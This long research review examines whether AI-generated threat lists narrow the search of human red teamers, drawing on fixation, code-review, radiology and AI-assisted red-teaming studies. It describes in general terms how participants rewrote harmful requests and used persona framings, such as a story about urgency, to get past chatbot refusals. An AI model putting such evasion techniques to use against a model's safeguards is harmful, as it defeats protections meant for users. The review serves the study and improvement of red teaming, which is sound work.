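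The fixation score measured only how much participants copied the experimenters' example. One participant entered the prompt "goddess" and drew three similar faces of women that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures but had little in common with the example robot. The researchers call this "fixation displacement", because the participant became fixated on the AI's images instead of the example.

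Fixation displacement would be easy to miss in a red team. A tester who ignores the company's threat list and spends the day on a chatbot's suggestions may look independent to anyone who compares the findings with the list. An experimenter would need a record of everything the tester saw, including private chats, to detect it. Not every participant fixated on the generator's output, however. Another participant began with prompts such as "dragon", drew a robot based on Einstein, and then abandoned it for an abstract design that looked nothing like the example.

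Participants chose when to use Midjourney and what to request, so the experiment is more like asking for suggestions during a search than reading a threat list beforehand. No group saw AI images without also seeing the example, so the experiment can't show how people would have drawn if the AI had been their only influence.

### Stories, gifts and brainstorming

Experiments with text give stronger evidence that AI help can improve individual work while reducing variety across the group. According to the 2025 survey, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that stories written with AI help were more creative but more like one another.

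Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a similar pattern in brainstorming when they reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung. In those experiments, people who used ChatGPT for everyday problems, such as thinking of a gift, had individually more creative ideas than people who used a web search or nothing. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that Lee and Chung designed the tasks to measure individual creativity, not the variety of a group's ideas. Variety matters more in red teaming than in choosing gifts, because nine of ten testers who find the same failure have wasted their time, while people buying for different friends have no reason to care if they choose the same gift.

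Neither result clearly shows whether the AI changed how people thought. People with ChatGPT open can copy its answers, and copied answers will resemble one another even if the people who copied them can still think as freely as before. This matters for threat lists because narrower thinking would reduce the number of failures testers find beyond the list, while copying alone might not.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) comes closer to measuring a change in people's ideas, because each participant had an initial idea before refining it with a model. The researchers measured how far each idea was from the centre of all the initial ideas in the same condition. Refined ideas were closer to that centre when the model offered suggestions or led the work, but not in the condition based on questions. This is a little worrying for red teaming, because people drifted towards the average even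 though they started with their own ideas. But the analysis was exploratory, and it used embeddings, so some of the drift could come from the model's wording.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) reports the reverse of the pattern for stories and gifts. In a large online experiment, people read a few example ideas before writing their own, which could then become examples for later participants. Some conditions mixed ideas from ChatGPT with the human ones. When there were many AI ideas among the examples, the group's ideas became more varied than with human examples alone, although individual ideas were no more creative.

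The results probably differ in part because the story and gift studies compared people who had AI with people who relied on their own, quite different, knowledge. In this experiment, everyone saw examples, and the AI's ideas took the place of ideas from earlier participants. People who pass ideas to one another may also converge, so outside ideas could have made theirs more varied again. A red team that has worked together for years might benefit in the same way, while a group of strangers from different fields might not.

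The best evidence on pooled effects outside the laboratory comes from Hao and colleagues' (2026) analysis of more than 41 million research papers, which Deng, Brucks and Toubia cite. In that analysis, AI tools increased individual scientists' productivity but reduced the range of topics that scientists studied as a whole. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be, because scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who work on topics with plenty of data may find it most useful.

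### Whether AI ideas narrow more than human ones

There is little sign that an individual fixates more on an AI's idea than on a human's. The avatar experiment was the most direct comparison, if image search counts as a source of mainly human pictures, and it showed almost no difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that replacing some human examples with AI ones even made the group's ideas more varied. Both results count against the idea that AI suggestions are especially hard to set aside, though neither experiment involved looking for faults.

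If every tester on a team reads the same list of ideas, sharing it may make their findings overlap, whether an AI or a colleague wrote it. Using an AI would then matter mainly because it affects how varied the list is. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who saw a more varied set of ideas produced more novel ones, so it may be worth using personas or several models to write the list. Nobody appears to have tested whether making a list of attacks more varied in this way also makes its readers' findings more varied.

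Ten testers who separately consult the same model may get much the same suggestions without realizing it, whereas ten who each consult a different colleague will probably hear different ones. In the fitness study, the first ideas from ten people covered about 14 categories, while the first ideas from ten AI sessions covered about nine with GPT-4o and four with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team leader may not know it either. A leader who didn't give out a list might assume the testers had searched independently, and so trust a capture-recapture estimate that was too low.

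## Reviewers who start from faults flagged by a machine

Unlike the designers in the fixation experiments, reviewers look for faults that already exist, and they can usually check whether a suspected fault is real. This might protect them from a list's influence, because a reviewer who has dealt with the flagged lines still has the rest of the program to read. Studies of code reviewers and radiologists test this possibility. They are closer to red teaming than the experiments on toys and cups, although most of them show participants locations to check rather than ideas for attacks.

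### An experiment with 29 developers

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) seeded 48 faults in programs of 75 to 528 lines. The faults included logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the code. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, wrote 72 reviews of these programs, 24 under each of three conditions.

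In one condition, reviewers started with only the code. In a second, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that named every seeded fault. The researchers wrote that review and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but told the reviewers it was generated automatically.

| | No list | GPT-4's review | Review naming every seeded fault |
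|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the reviewer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported about 50% more issues than those with no list, but they found no more of the seeded faults. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. On average, they gave 2.2 to the seeded faults, 1.8 to the other issues that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 to the other issues that GPT-4 found. The two raters agreed only loosely, though they seldom gave the same issue opposite ratings.

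GPT-4 had already named 42% of the seeded faults on average, so the reviewers who started from its list seem to have added very few. The two percentages don't establish Tufano and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the list biased the reviewers' search, though it may be right. If GPT-4 named only faults that the reviewers would have found anyway, reviewers who searched as well as they would have without the list would still finish at 50%. If the faults GPT-4 named were unrelated to the ones people notice, the same reviewers would keep its 42%, find half of the remaining 58%, and reach 71%. Any bias therefore lowered the reviewers' total by somewhere between zero and about 21 percentage points, depending on how much the faults GPT-4 named overlap with those the reviewers would find on their own. Separate results for the seeded faults on and off GPT-4's list would narrow this range.

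The experiment was also small. Tufano and colleagues estimated that reviewers had almost exactly the same odds of finding a seeded fault with GPT-4's review as without it, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half those odds to about double. They warn that the study may have had too few participants and ask for replications.

### As many lines each, but fewer as a group

A typical review covered about as many lines with a list as without one. But together, the reviews that started from GPT-4's list covered 23% fewer distinct lines than the unaided reviews, and those that started from the complete list covered 16% fewer. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented, while three reviewers with GPT-4's list raised three such issues.

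Some of this fall would occur even if nobody searched differently. Reviewers who keep the same supplied comments will all have comments on the same lines, however widely each reads the rest of the program. But the supplied comments didn't make each review cover more lines, so they probably replaced some comments that the reviewer would have made elsewhere. A fairer test of narrowing would leave out the flagged lines and compare the rest.

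The number of issues gives another rough check. Reviewers contributed 4.7 issues of their own, not counting those they kept from GPT-4, compared with 7.7 for unaided reviewers. The difference is a loss only if fewer than three of the 7.7 would have been on GPT-4's list anyway.

The overlap may well have been smaller. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 real code changes with human reviews of the same changes, and found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the human reviewers' points. At that rate, about 6.9 of an unaided reviewer's 7.7 issues would be missing from the list, and a reviewer who started from the list would have found nearly a third fewer of those. This is only a guess, because it combines two studies of quite different code. A team might still want the list, because ChatGPT also raised many issues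 that the human reviewers hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

### A list that names every seeded fault

A model from late 2026 would presumably identify far more than 42% of such faults, so the results for GPT-4's review, which come from a 2023 model, may be a poor guide to current tools. The condition with the complete list is more relevant, because it simulates a tool far more accurate than any that existed at the time. Reviewers given that list kept all the supplied issues, so they usually reported every seeded fault, twice as many as unaided reviewers did. But as a group they still commented on fewer distinct lines. A more accurate list clearly improves the review, but it doesn't seem to stop reviewers from concentrating on the same places.

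Individually, these reviewers seem to have found almost as many other issues as unaided reviewers did. Excluding the four seeded faults, their reviews contained 5.6 issues. Unaided reviews contained about 5.7, after subtracting the roughly two seeded faults that those reviewers found themselves. GPT-4's list may have led reviewers to miss more because it was longer as well as less accurate. Checking nine comments, some of them wrong or trivial, could take more attention than checking four good ones. The experiment varied length and accuracy together, so it can't separate their effects.

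A study that gives reviewers a complete list of the seeded faults also can't measure the most important harm from narrowing, which is that reviewers miss faults the list omits. In practice even a very good model will omit something, probably something hard to find. To measure that harm, a study would need to give reviewers an excellent list with one or two serious faults deliberately left off.

No such experiment on code review appears to exist. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a study of AI review agents, still cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as its controlled evidence that AI reviews redirect attention. It also describes an industrial study of 4,335 code changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant. The industrial study doesn't show what developers overlook as a result of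 using the comments.

### One comment from an earlier reviewer

An older experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review one of two short code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then checked who found the other bug of that type and who found the bug of a different type.

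In one change, the comment was about a missing check for a null value, meaning an absent input. Reviewers rarely look for this because they expect the code that supplies the input to have checked it. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that the code handles wrongly. Reviewers normally look for these.

| Subject of the comment | Found the second bug of that type: comment shown / not shown | Found the bug of a different type: comment shown / not shown |
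|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | 13 of 21 / 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 / 14 of 17 |
| Corner case | 10 of 22 / 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 / 16 of 25 |

The null-check comment raised detection of the second such bug from 12% to 62%. Spadini and colleagues describe it as a reminder of something reviewers would otherwise forget to check. The corner-case comment made no significant difference, presumably because reviewers were already looking for corner cases.

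This is the reverse of part-list cueing, in which seeing one item makes others of its kind harder to think of. It probably happened because the second bug was on the screen, so reviewers only had to recognise it once they knew what to look for, rather than retrieve it from memory. Red teaming involves both recognising failures and thinking them up. A red teamer can spot a wrong permission in a configuration file, but has to invent a new cover story for a jailbreak.

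Seeing a comment didn't make reviewers significantly less likely to find the different type of bug, and Spadini and colleagues conclude that their data give no reason to hide reviewers' comments from one another. However, reviewers who saw a comment did slightly worse in both code changes. Across the two changes, 63% of them found the different type of bug, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 29 points worse to 11 points better, so the experiment didn't detect narrowing but was too small to rule out a fairly large amount.

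### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found a significant drop in how many seeded faults an individual detected. Tufano and colleagues saw a sign of narrowing because their reviewers, as a group, covered fewer lines. Spadini and colleagues looked only at whether each person found particular bugs, so they did not measure group coverage.

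The amount of help also differed greatly. The researchers asked participants to continue from a single comment by a colleague, so the participants still had to do the review themselves. GPT-4's review had about nine issues, and a reviewer could have submitted it with a few edits. Someone who starts from a draft that complete may spend the session checking it.

The definition of a fault may also have mattered. Spadini and colleagues told reviewers to ignore design and maintainability and report only bugs, of which there were three. The other experiment accepted any quality issue, so reviewers could always find more to say about a flagged passage and could more easily fill a review without looking elsewhere.

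Finally, the comment that helped was about something reviewers usually neglect, while most of GPT-4's comments were probably about more familiar things. This fits the finding from design studies that people gain more from uncommon examples. The comments also came from a person in one experiment and a machine in the other, but neither experiment compared the two, so the effect of the source is unknown.

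A threat list with 300 entries is more like GPT-4's review than like a colleague's single remark. But one unfamiliar entry could work as a reminder. A tester who reads that an internal setting might switch off a chatbot's filters may go on to check its other settings.

Testers may still want to see the AI's ideas before they start, even if this narrows their search. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at a Swedish car-software company try two versions of an AI assistant. One summarised each change and pointed out possible problems before the developer began. The other only answered questions, partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that highlighted lines draw attention away from other areas. The developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes.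 The study recorded their opinions but didn't count the faults they missed.

### Finding one abnormality and missing the next

Radiologists call a related problem satisfaction of search. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a greater tendency to miss an abnormality after finding another one. In an imagined example from *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, AI software flags a lesion already reported on an earlier scan. The radiologist agrees and stops looking, and a small cluster of suspicious calcium deposits in the other breast goes unreported.

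An experiment on chest X-rays comes closest to the case where a reviewer starts from an excellent list of faults that omits a serious one. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) used 57 X-rays, half of which showed real abnormalities of various kinds. Sixteen readers looked at each X-ray twice, once unaltered and once with an artificial lung nodule added. Whenever the nodule was present, a simulated computer prompt marked only the nodule.

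Readers were worse at detecting the real abnormalities when the nodule and its prompt were present. The ROC area, which is the chance that a reader rates an abnormal X-ray as more suspicious than a normal one, fell from 0.68 to 0.65, where 0.5 would be guessing. The drop is small, but it occurred even though the prompts were never wrong.

The prompt may not have caused the drop in detection. In an earlier experiment without prompts, the added nodule reduced detection by an amount that didn't differ significantly from the drop with prompts. Finding one problem may be enough to weaken the search for others, with or without a prompt. A red teamer without a list also finds a first failure eventually, so some of this loss would occur anyway. A list would add to it mainly by supplying more early successes.

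Unaided searches also leave large gaps, so a list that narrows the search narrows one that was already incomplete. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammograms were in areas the radiologist never searched. It adds that radiologists inspect only about half of an image before deciding that it contains no lesion.

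### Stopping early

A machine's marks can also lead people to end a search sooner. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested this with 163 people, most recruited online. Participants decided whether an image contained a letter T among several Ls, on a cloudy background designed to resemble breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T.

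One group saw no marks. The other two sometimes saw a red circle around one of the letters. When an image contained a T, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other.

| | No circles | Circle usually right | Circle usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T found, all images containing one | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| T found when the circle marked it | no circle | 89% | 84% |
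| T found when the circle marked an L | no circle | 42% | 62% |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T (circle present in the last two groups) | 4.4 s | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

The reliable circles helped overall, but people missed far more of the targets that the circles failed to mark. They also spent about a quarter less time on images without a T. The unreliable circles did no such harm, even though people still looked at the circled letter early. Better AI may therefore not solve the problem, because as threat lists improve, testers will have better reasons to trust them and may stop looking sooner for whatever the lists leave out.

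The list can still help reviewers find more faults overall. People shown the reliable circles found 89% of marked targets and 42% of unmarked ones, while unaided people found 63% of all targets. At those rates, the circles would improve overall detection if they marked more than about 45% of the targets. That calculation counts every target equally, which a developer worried about one catastrophic failure wouldn't do.

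Some of the early quitting was also sensible, because no image had more than one T, and when a reliable circle was on an L, there was only a 20% chance of a T anywhere else. A chatbot can have any number of failures, so a red teamer who finds that a listed attack doesn't work has learned little about unlisted attacks. Quitting at that point would be a worse decision for red teamers than it was for the people looking for letters.

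Eye-movement evidence partly fits this pattern. In a 2012 experiment that Moher and colleagues describe, people looked at less of the image when computer marks were present, and they were more likely to miss a target when a mark highlighted something else. However, they didn't respond faster, as people who stop searching early usually do.

The people in these experiments weren't radiologists, and the images took seconds to search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) also reports results from novices, but for real mammograms. In the earlier experiments that Kunar summarises, people missed many more cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place, and also when no prompt appeared. The case with no prompt is most like a failure that a threat list omits. In Kunar's own experiments, people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched before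 seeing the prompts, but another study suggests that expecting prompts later can make the first search less thorough. When people could choose whether to see a prompt, they chose to see it on only 34% of the images. A tool that shows attack ideas only when testers ask for them may therefore have little influence on testers, whether helpful or harmful.

Professional readers have also become faster with AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for two radiologists to read an exam from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. The radiologists may have missed more cancers because they searched for less time, or because they were more reluctant to call anything suspicious when the AI hadn't.

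Early stopping doesn't explain the code review results. Developers who started from a list took longer on average than those who didn't, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Any narrowing of their search happened while they were still working.

### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as accepting an automated recommendation and disregarding information that contradicts it. The review cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

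These effects are very large, but they are effects on judgement more than on search. The radiologists could see the whole image and accepted the wrong rating for it. A red teamer is in a similar position when a model labels a chatbot's reply harmless and the red teamer moves on. The risk is smaller when the AI only proposes an attack, because the red teamer can try it and see whether it works.

People can also take the absence of a mark to mean that nothing is wrong. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a physician who withdrew a correct finding because the software hadn't marked it. One case shows only that this can happen. But in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, many readers assumed that the software's makers had designed it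 to catch nearly everything, so they weren't much concerned about aneurysms it might miss. This is close to omission neglect, caused by trust in the software. A tester might likewise dismiss an odd reply because it matches nothing on the list.

Reviewers don't always defer to the machine, however. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, also describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a similar effect. When the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI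 raised more false alarms. Red teamers may likewise be more willing to doubt a list of attack ideas if they know a model wrote it than if it came from a senior colleague.

AI help can also improve detection overall. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* tested software that covers all categories of abnormality on a chest X-ray. With its help, 24 physicians' average sensitivity rose from 76% to 86%, and their specificity rose slightly. The broader a tool's coverage, the fewer faults fall outside it for people to miss. But the abnormalities a chest X-ray can show are fairly well known, and no one has a comparable catalogue of the ways a new AI model can fail.

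People can often find the abnormalities that software misses. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, the software detected 93% of the distinct lesions but only half of the obscure ones. It missed 13 lesions, but 12 of them were found by at least one human reader. It helped readers find 78 of the 117 lesions they had missed on their own. The readers first looked at the images without the software, so the study shows how much people and software can add to each other when people search independently.

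### How to tell them apart

Fixation, early stopping and automation bias can all leave the same failure undiscovered. A record of what testers tried would help to distinguish them.

| | What the tester does | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Keeps trying variations on the listed attacks | Attempts all day, most of them close to an entry |
| Early stopping | Works through the list and ends the search | Few attempts after the last entry |
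| Automation bias | Accepts the machine's verdict despite evidence against it | An attempt that exposed the failure, and no report of it |

Researchers who study radiologists use eye movements to make a similar distinction. *Errors in visual search* describes a scheme that sorts misses by how long the person looked at the target. A miss is a search error if they never looked at it, a recognition error if they only glanced at it, and a decision error if they looked for longer. Early stopping should produce mostly search errors, while automation bias should produce more recognition and decision errors. Fixation would also leave places unsearched, so telling it from early stopping requires knowing how long the person kept searching.

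In red teaming, the equivalent of looking at a target is seeing the output that reveals the failure. An experimenter could search the transcripts for failures that testers triggered but didn't report. If there are many, giving testers more time wouldn't help, because they had already seen the failures they missed.

### A long review can look like a thorough one

Companies seldom keep eye movements or full logs, and managers often judge a review by its comments. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) used 330,343 code changes from 182 open-source projects to examine whether comments are a good sign of coverage. Files that later needed a bug fix were slightly more likely than others to have received comments during review. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which also tend to have more bugs, so this doesn't mean that comments do harm. But files with many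 comments weren't any safer. A file with no comments might have been correct, or the reviewer might have read it without commenting or skipped it.

The order in which reviewers see files can affect what they find, even when nobody gives them a list of faults. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 developers review five files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for some developers. For one of the bugs, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. Position made no difference for the other bug. A team that works through 300 listed attacks in order may similarly test the last hundred with less care, yet report all 300 as done.

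An AI-written list can make this kind of evidence more misleading. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviews that started from GPT-4's list averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for unaided reviews, but didn't cover more lines. Reviewers given the list were not less confident either, averaging 3.7 out of 5 compared with 3.5 without a list. A manager comparing the reports would see 12 issues per review instead of eight, but would notice that the reviewers had commented on more of the same lines only by comparing different reviews of the same program.

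## What studies of AI-assisted red teaming show

Red teamers have to come up with more of their own ideas about what to try than code reviewers or radiologists do. A few researchers have observed people using one AI model to help them attack or audit another. They mostly counted how many failures people found or how often attacks worked. Few checked whether different people found different failures, and none appears to have counted failures that the AI's suggestions didn't cover.

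### Eleven practitioners and their personas

To test the PersonaTeaming interface, Deng and colleagues had 11 industry practitioners attack a model in three sessions. In the first, which lasted about ten minutes, participants rewrote three harmful requests by hand to get past the model's refusals. In the second, also about ten minutes, they could choose from fixed risk categories and attack styles, and an AI rewrote the requests to match. In the third, which lasted half an hour, they wrote personas, edited the attacks the AI produced from those personas, and could ask the AI for suggestions.

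Several participants said the suggestions helped most when they were stuck repeating the same few strategies. Five described the opposite of fixation, in which a suggestion led them to a framing it didn't contain. For example, one participant saw a suggestion about a persona's technical skill, tried a story about professional urgency instead, and got past the model's refusal.

Discomfort may also have kept people's own searches narrow. Participants who wrote a persona based on themselves were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than those who invented a character. One said that writing "I" felt too close and that they kept pulling back. AI-written attacks might therefore widen a search by sparing testers some of the unpleasant writing.

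Participants who made more edits to the AI-written attacks had more successes (correlation 0.79, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.94). But each edit was probably another chance to succeed, so the correlation would appear even if editing worked no better than any other attempt. Participants whose attacks were showing progress may also have kept editing. Those who wrote more personas had fewer successes (correlation −0.68), perhaps only because writing personas left them less time to edit. Deng and colleagues say they reported only what was robust in their data, and selecting the clearest results from a small sample tends to exaggerate them.

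The study can't show whether the AI's ideas widened or narrowed the search. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain any change. The last session was also three times as long as the others, and there was no comparison group that worked without AI in every session. The evidence that suggestions broke repetitive patterns comes mainly from participants' own accounts, and the academics who saw the peanut press also tended to think it had influenced them for the better.

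The researchers also gave participants the harmful requests they started from, and counted successful attacks rather than kinds of failure. Deng and colleagues call for a larger controlled experiment.

### Auditors who received 13 topics

In AdaTest, a tool that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, a person and a helper model work together to test another model. The person writes a few tests, the helper model proposes similar ones, and the person checks the results and sorts them into topics before asking for more. According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey of ways to evaluate AI-written text, AdaTest made users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs. But because the helper model proposes tests similar to existing ones, it could produce many variations on a single weakness.

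Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues warned in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) that AdaTest's suggestions were likely to lack diversity. They built AdaTest++, which lets people ask for a particular kind of test in plain language, and tried it with six employees of a technology company, who each had 30 minutes. Three looked for bias against groups of people in a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. They received 13 topics, such as age and body type, some of which already contained tests. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot and received only two example failures.

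The auditors with 13 topics each picked one and tested for biases they already knew about, and "did not engage in open exploration". The auditors without topics drew on their own lives and surroundings. One noticed a children's maths textbook nearby and began testing the bot's arithmetic. On average, the auditors with topics found more failures (27.6 against 19.6) but created fewer new topics (3.3 against 5.6).

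This result fits the worry about threat lists, and it is the most direct observation of it in people testing an AI model. But the evidence is weak, because each group had only three people and the groups had different tasks. The researchers had told the auditors with topics to look for bias against social groups, so these auditors stayed within the topics partly because they were following instructions. They also had less need to create new topics. The 13 topics came from earlier published research rather than from an AI.

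The AI's suggestions may even have widened the search. The two people who created the most topics, one from each group, both relied heavily on the model's suggestions. Perhaps the topics people saw at the start kept them in familiar areas, while the tests they requested later showed them new ones, but six people are far too few to tell.

Rastogi and colleagues made a rough count of distinct findings. The six auditors created 27 topics in total, and only two overlapped. However, people with such different tasks would seldom create the same topic anyway. The researchers didn't separately count failures that fell outside the 13 topics or were unlike the two examples.

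They also saw signs of confirmation bias. Two auditors who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the tests it passed. A threat list could give testers similar suspicions, and they might spend hours collecting evidence for one of them.

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI assistant for annotators paid to write questions that a model would answer wrongly. The assistant suggested questions, which annotators could accept, change or reject. With its help, annotators worked over 30% faster, and the model answered their questions wrongly more than five times as often. Neither figure measures how varied the questions were. Training on the assisted questions did improve models on several question-answering tasks, compared with training on adversarial questions that people wrote without the assistant. That would be a little surprising if the assisted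 questions had all exploited the same weakness.

### People who imagined harms with an AI's help

When people can copy an AI's ideas, it is hard to tell whether those ideas change what they think of for themselves. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) partly avoids this problem because participants listed harms without help both before and after using an AI tool. The 42 participants worked at Google and had experience writing prompts for LLMs. They first spent ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then considered software that detects toxic text, using one of three aids that the researchers assigned largely at random. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser on their own.

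Two of the aids were versions of an AI tool that suggests how people might use a product, whom it might affect and what harm could follow. People who used the full version listed 2.4 more harms at the end than at the start, and those who used a simpler version listed 3.0 more. The third aid was a written guide with questions and 20 categories of harm, and people who used it listed 0.1 fewer. The AI's suggestions had been about a different product and were no longer on the screen, so simple copying is unlikely to explain the gains. This is good evidence that an AI's ideas don't always make individuals think of fewer harms.

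It is less clear that the AI tool was better than the guide. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group changed, not whether the groups changed by different amounts. They suggest the guide may have tired people. No one worked without help for the whole study, and the guide was also a kind of list.

The researchers counted the harms each person named, but not how many distinct harms each group named or how many went beyond the suggestions. Those counts could lead to a different conclusion. Before using the aids, most participants started by considering how the software could fail. Afterward, more of them started with how people would use the product. A whole team that switched to this method might think of more harms to users but overlook some technical failures.

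*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) comes closest to a trial of threat lists. The researchers randomly assigned 11 teams of young chatbot users (40 people) to start from one of two equally long lists of risks from companion chatbots. Six teams received a list written by AI, and five received one written by people who work on AI. To produce the AI list, the researchers had a model play many people with an interest in the product, such as parents and clinicians, and pass ideas from one to another. Each team then brainstormed the consequences of the risks, the consequences of those consequences, and so on.

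| Average number of risks per team | List written by people | AI-written list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams that started from the AI's list also named an average of 3.5 risks from failures and limitations of the AI system, while the other teams named none. The teams with the AI's list named slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 compared with 1.5). An AI-written list therefore doesn't necessarily limit a team more than a human-written one, but Zhou and colleagues designed theirs to be unusually varied, and a list from a single prompt might do worse.

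Because every team saw a list, the experiment can't show whether either list narrowed the search. Both might have narrowed it, the AI's list less than the other. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many distinct risks the teams found between them, or how many risks weren't on the list a team had read. The extra risks about system failures might have come from the AI's list.

The same paper also compares AI-generated risks with 244 risks that 45 practitioners had named in eight earlier workshops without seeing any list. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched one generated by any of the AI systems in the comparison. This supports the premise that AI-written lists are incomplete, though it doesn't show how serious the missing risks were. The workshops come from related work by Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia on when and how AI should assist this kind of brainstorming.

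### High success rates without wide coverage

Crucible is a website where people attack AI models to solve challenges, such as making a chatbot reveal hidden text. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand.

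Users working by hand and users with automation covered almost the same number of challenges, although their success rates differed by 22 percentage points. According to the paper's breakdown by challenge, users working by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges at least once, and users with automation solved 29. The difference in coverage is small mainly because many more people worked by hand, and a group needs only one person to solve each challenge. A developer who looked only at success rates might replace a large, varied group of testers with a few who automate, and gain little coverage.

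Users chose whether to automate, so the data don't show that automation caused the higher success rate. Those who automated may have been more skilled or more persistent. Users also had more reason to automate hard challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

Even the count of solved challenges measures only part of what a red team needs to know. The organisers decided in advance what counted as a success, so a user who found another serious flaw got no credit unless it also solved the challenge. AI agents that run attacks have the same limitation. Help Net Security describes one that ran 674 attacks in about three hours, 85% of which succeeded. The attacks were limited to 68 goals, so a higher success rate would not have revealed a harm outside them.

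CSET (2024) drew a similar conclusion from talks and conversations at DEF CON, a hacker conference. It considers tools that automate prompt testing useful, particularly for repeating a test many times, but they can't decide which flaws a team should look for and handle only certain kinds of input. A team that relied on one could miss an attacker who gets text to the model by a route that bypasses the model's safeguards. This is CSET's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with Anthropic's contractor setting.

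The instructions for a red-teaming exercise also affect what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some instructions contain complete worked attacks while others have no examples. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker. Its attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, because an exercise can't rule out harms that no one was asked to look for.

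The higher success rate doesn't show that examples widened the search. The attacker may have repeated the patterns in the examples, much as Tava's attackers became less varied as they succeeded more often. The evidence on examples is also weaker than the experiment's 20,812 usable results suggest, because whether a version contained examples depended entirely on which of the five original sets it came from. The averages imply that only two of the five had examples, and those two may have differed from the others in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues regard the simulations as a reason to study human red teamers, not a substitute for doing so.

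### A trial that could answer the question

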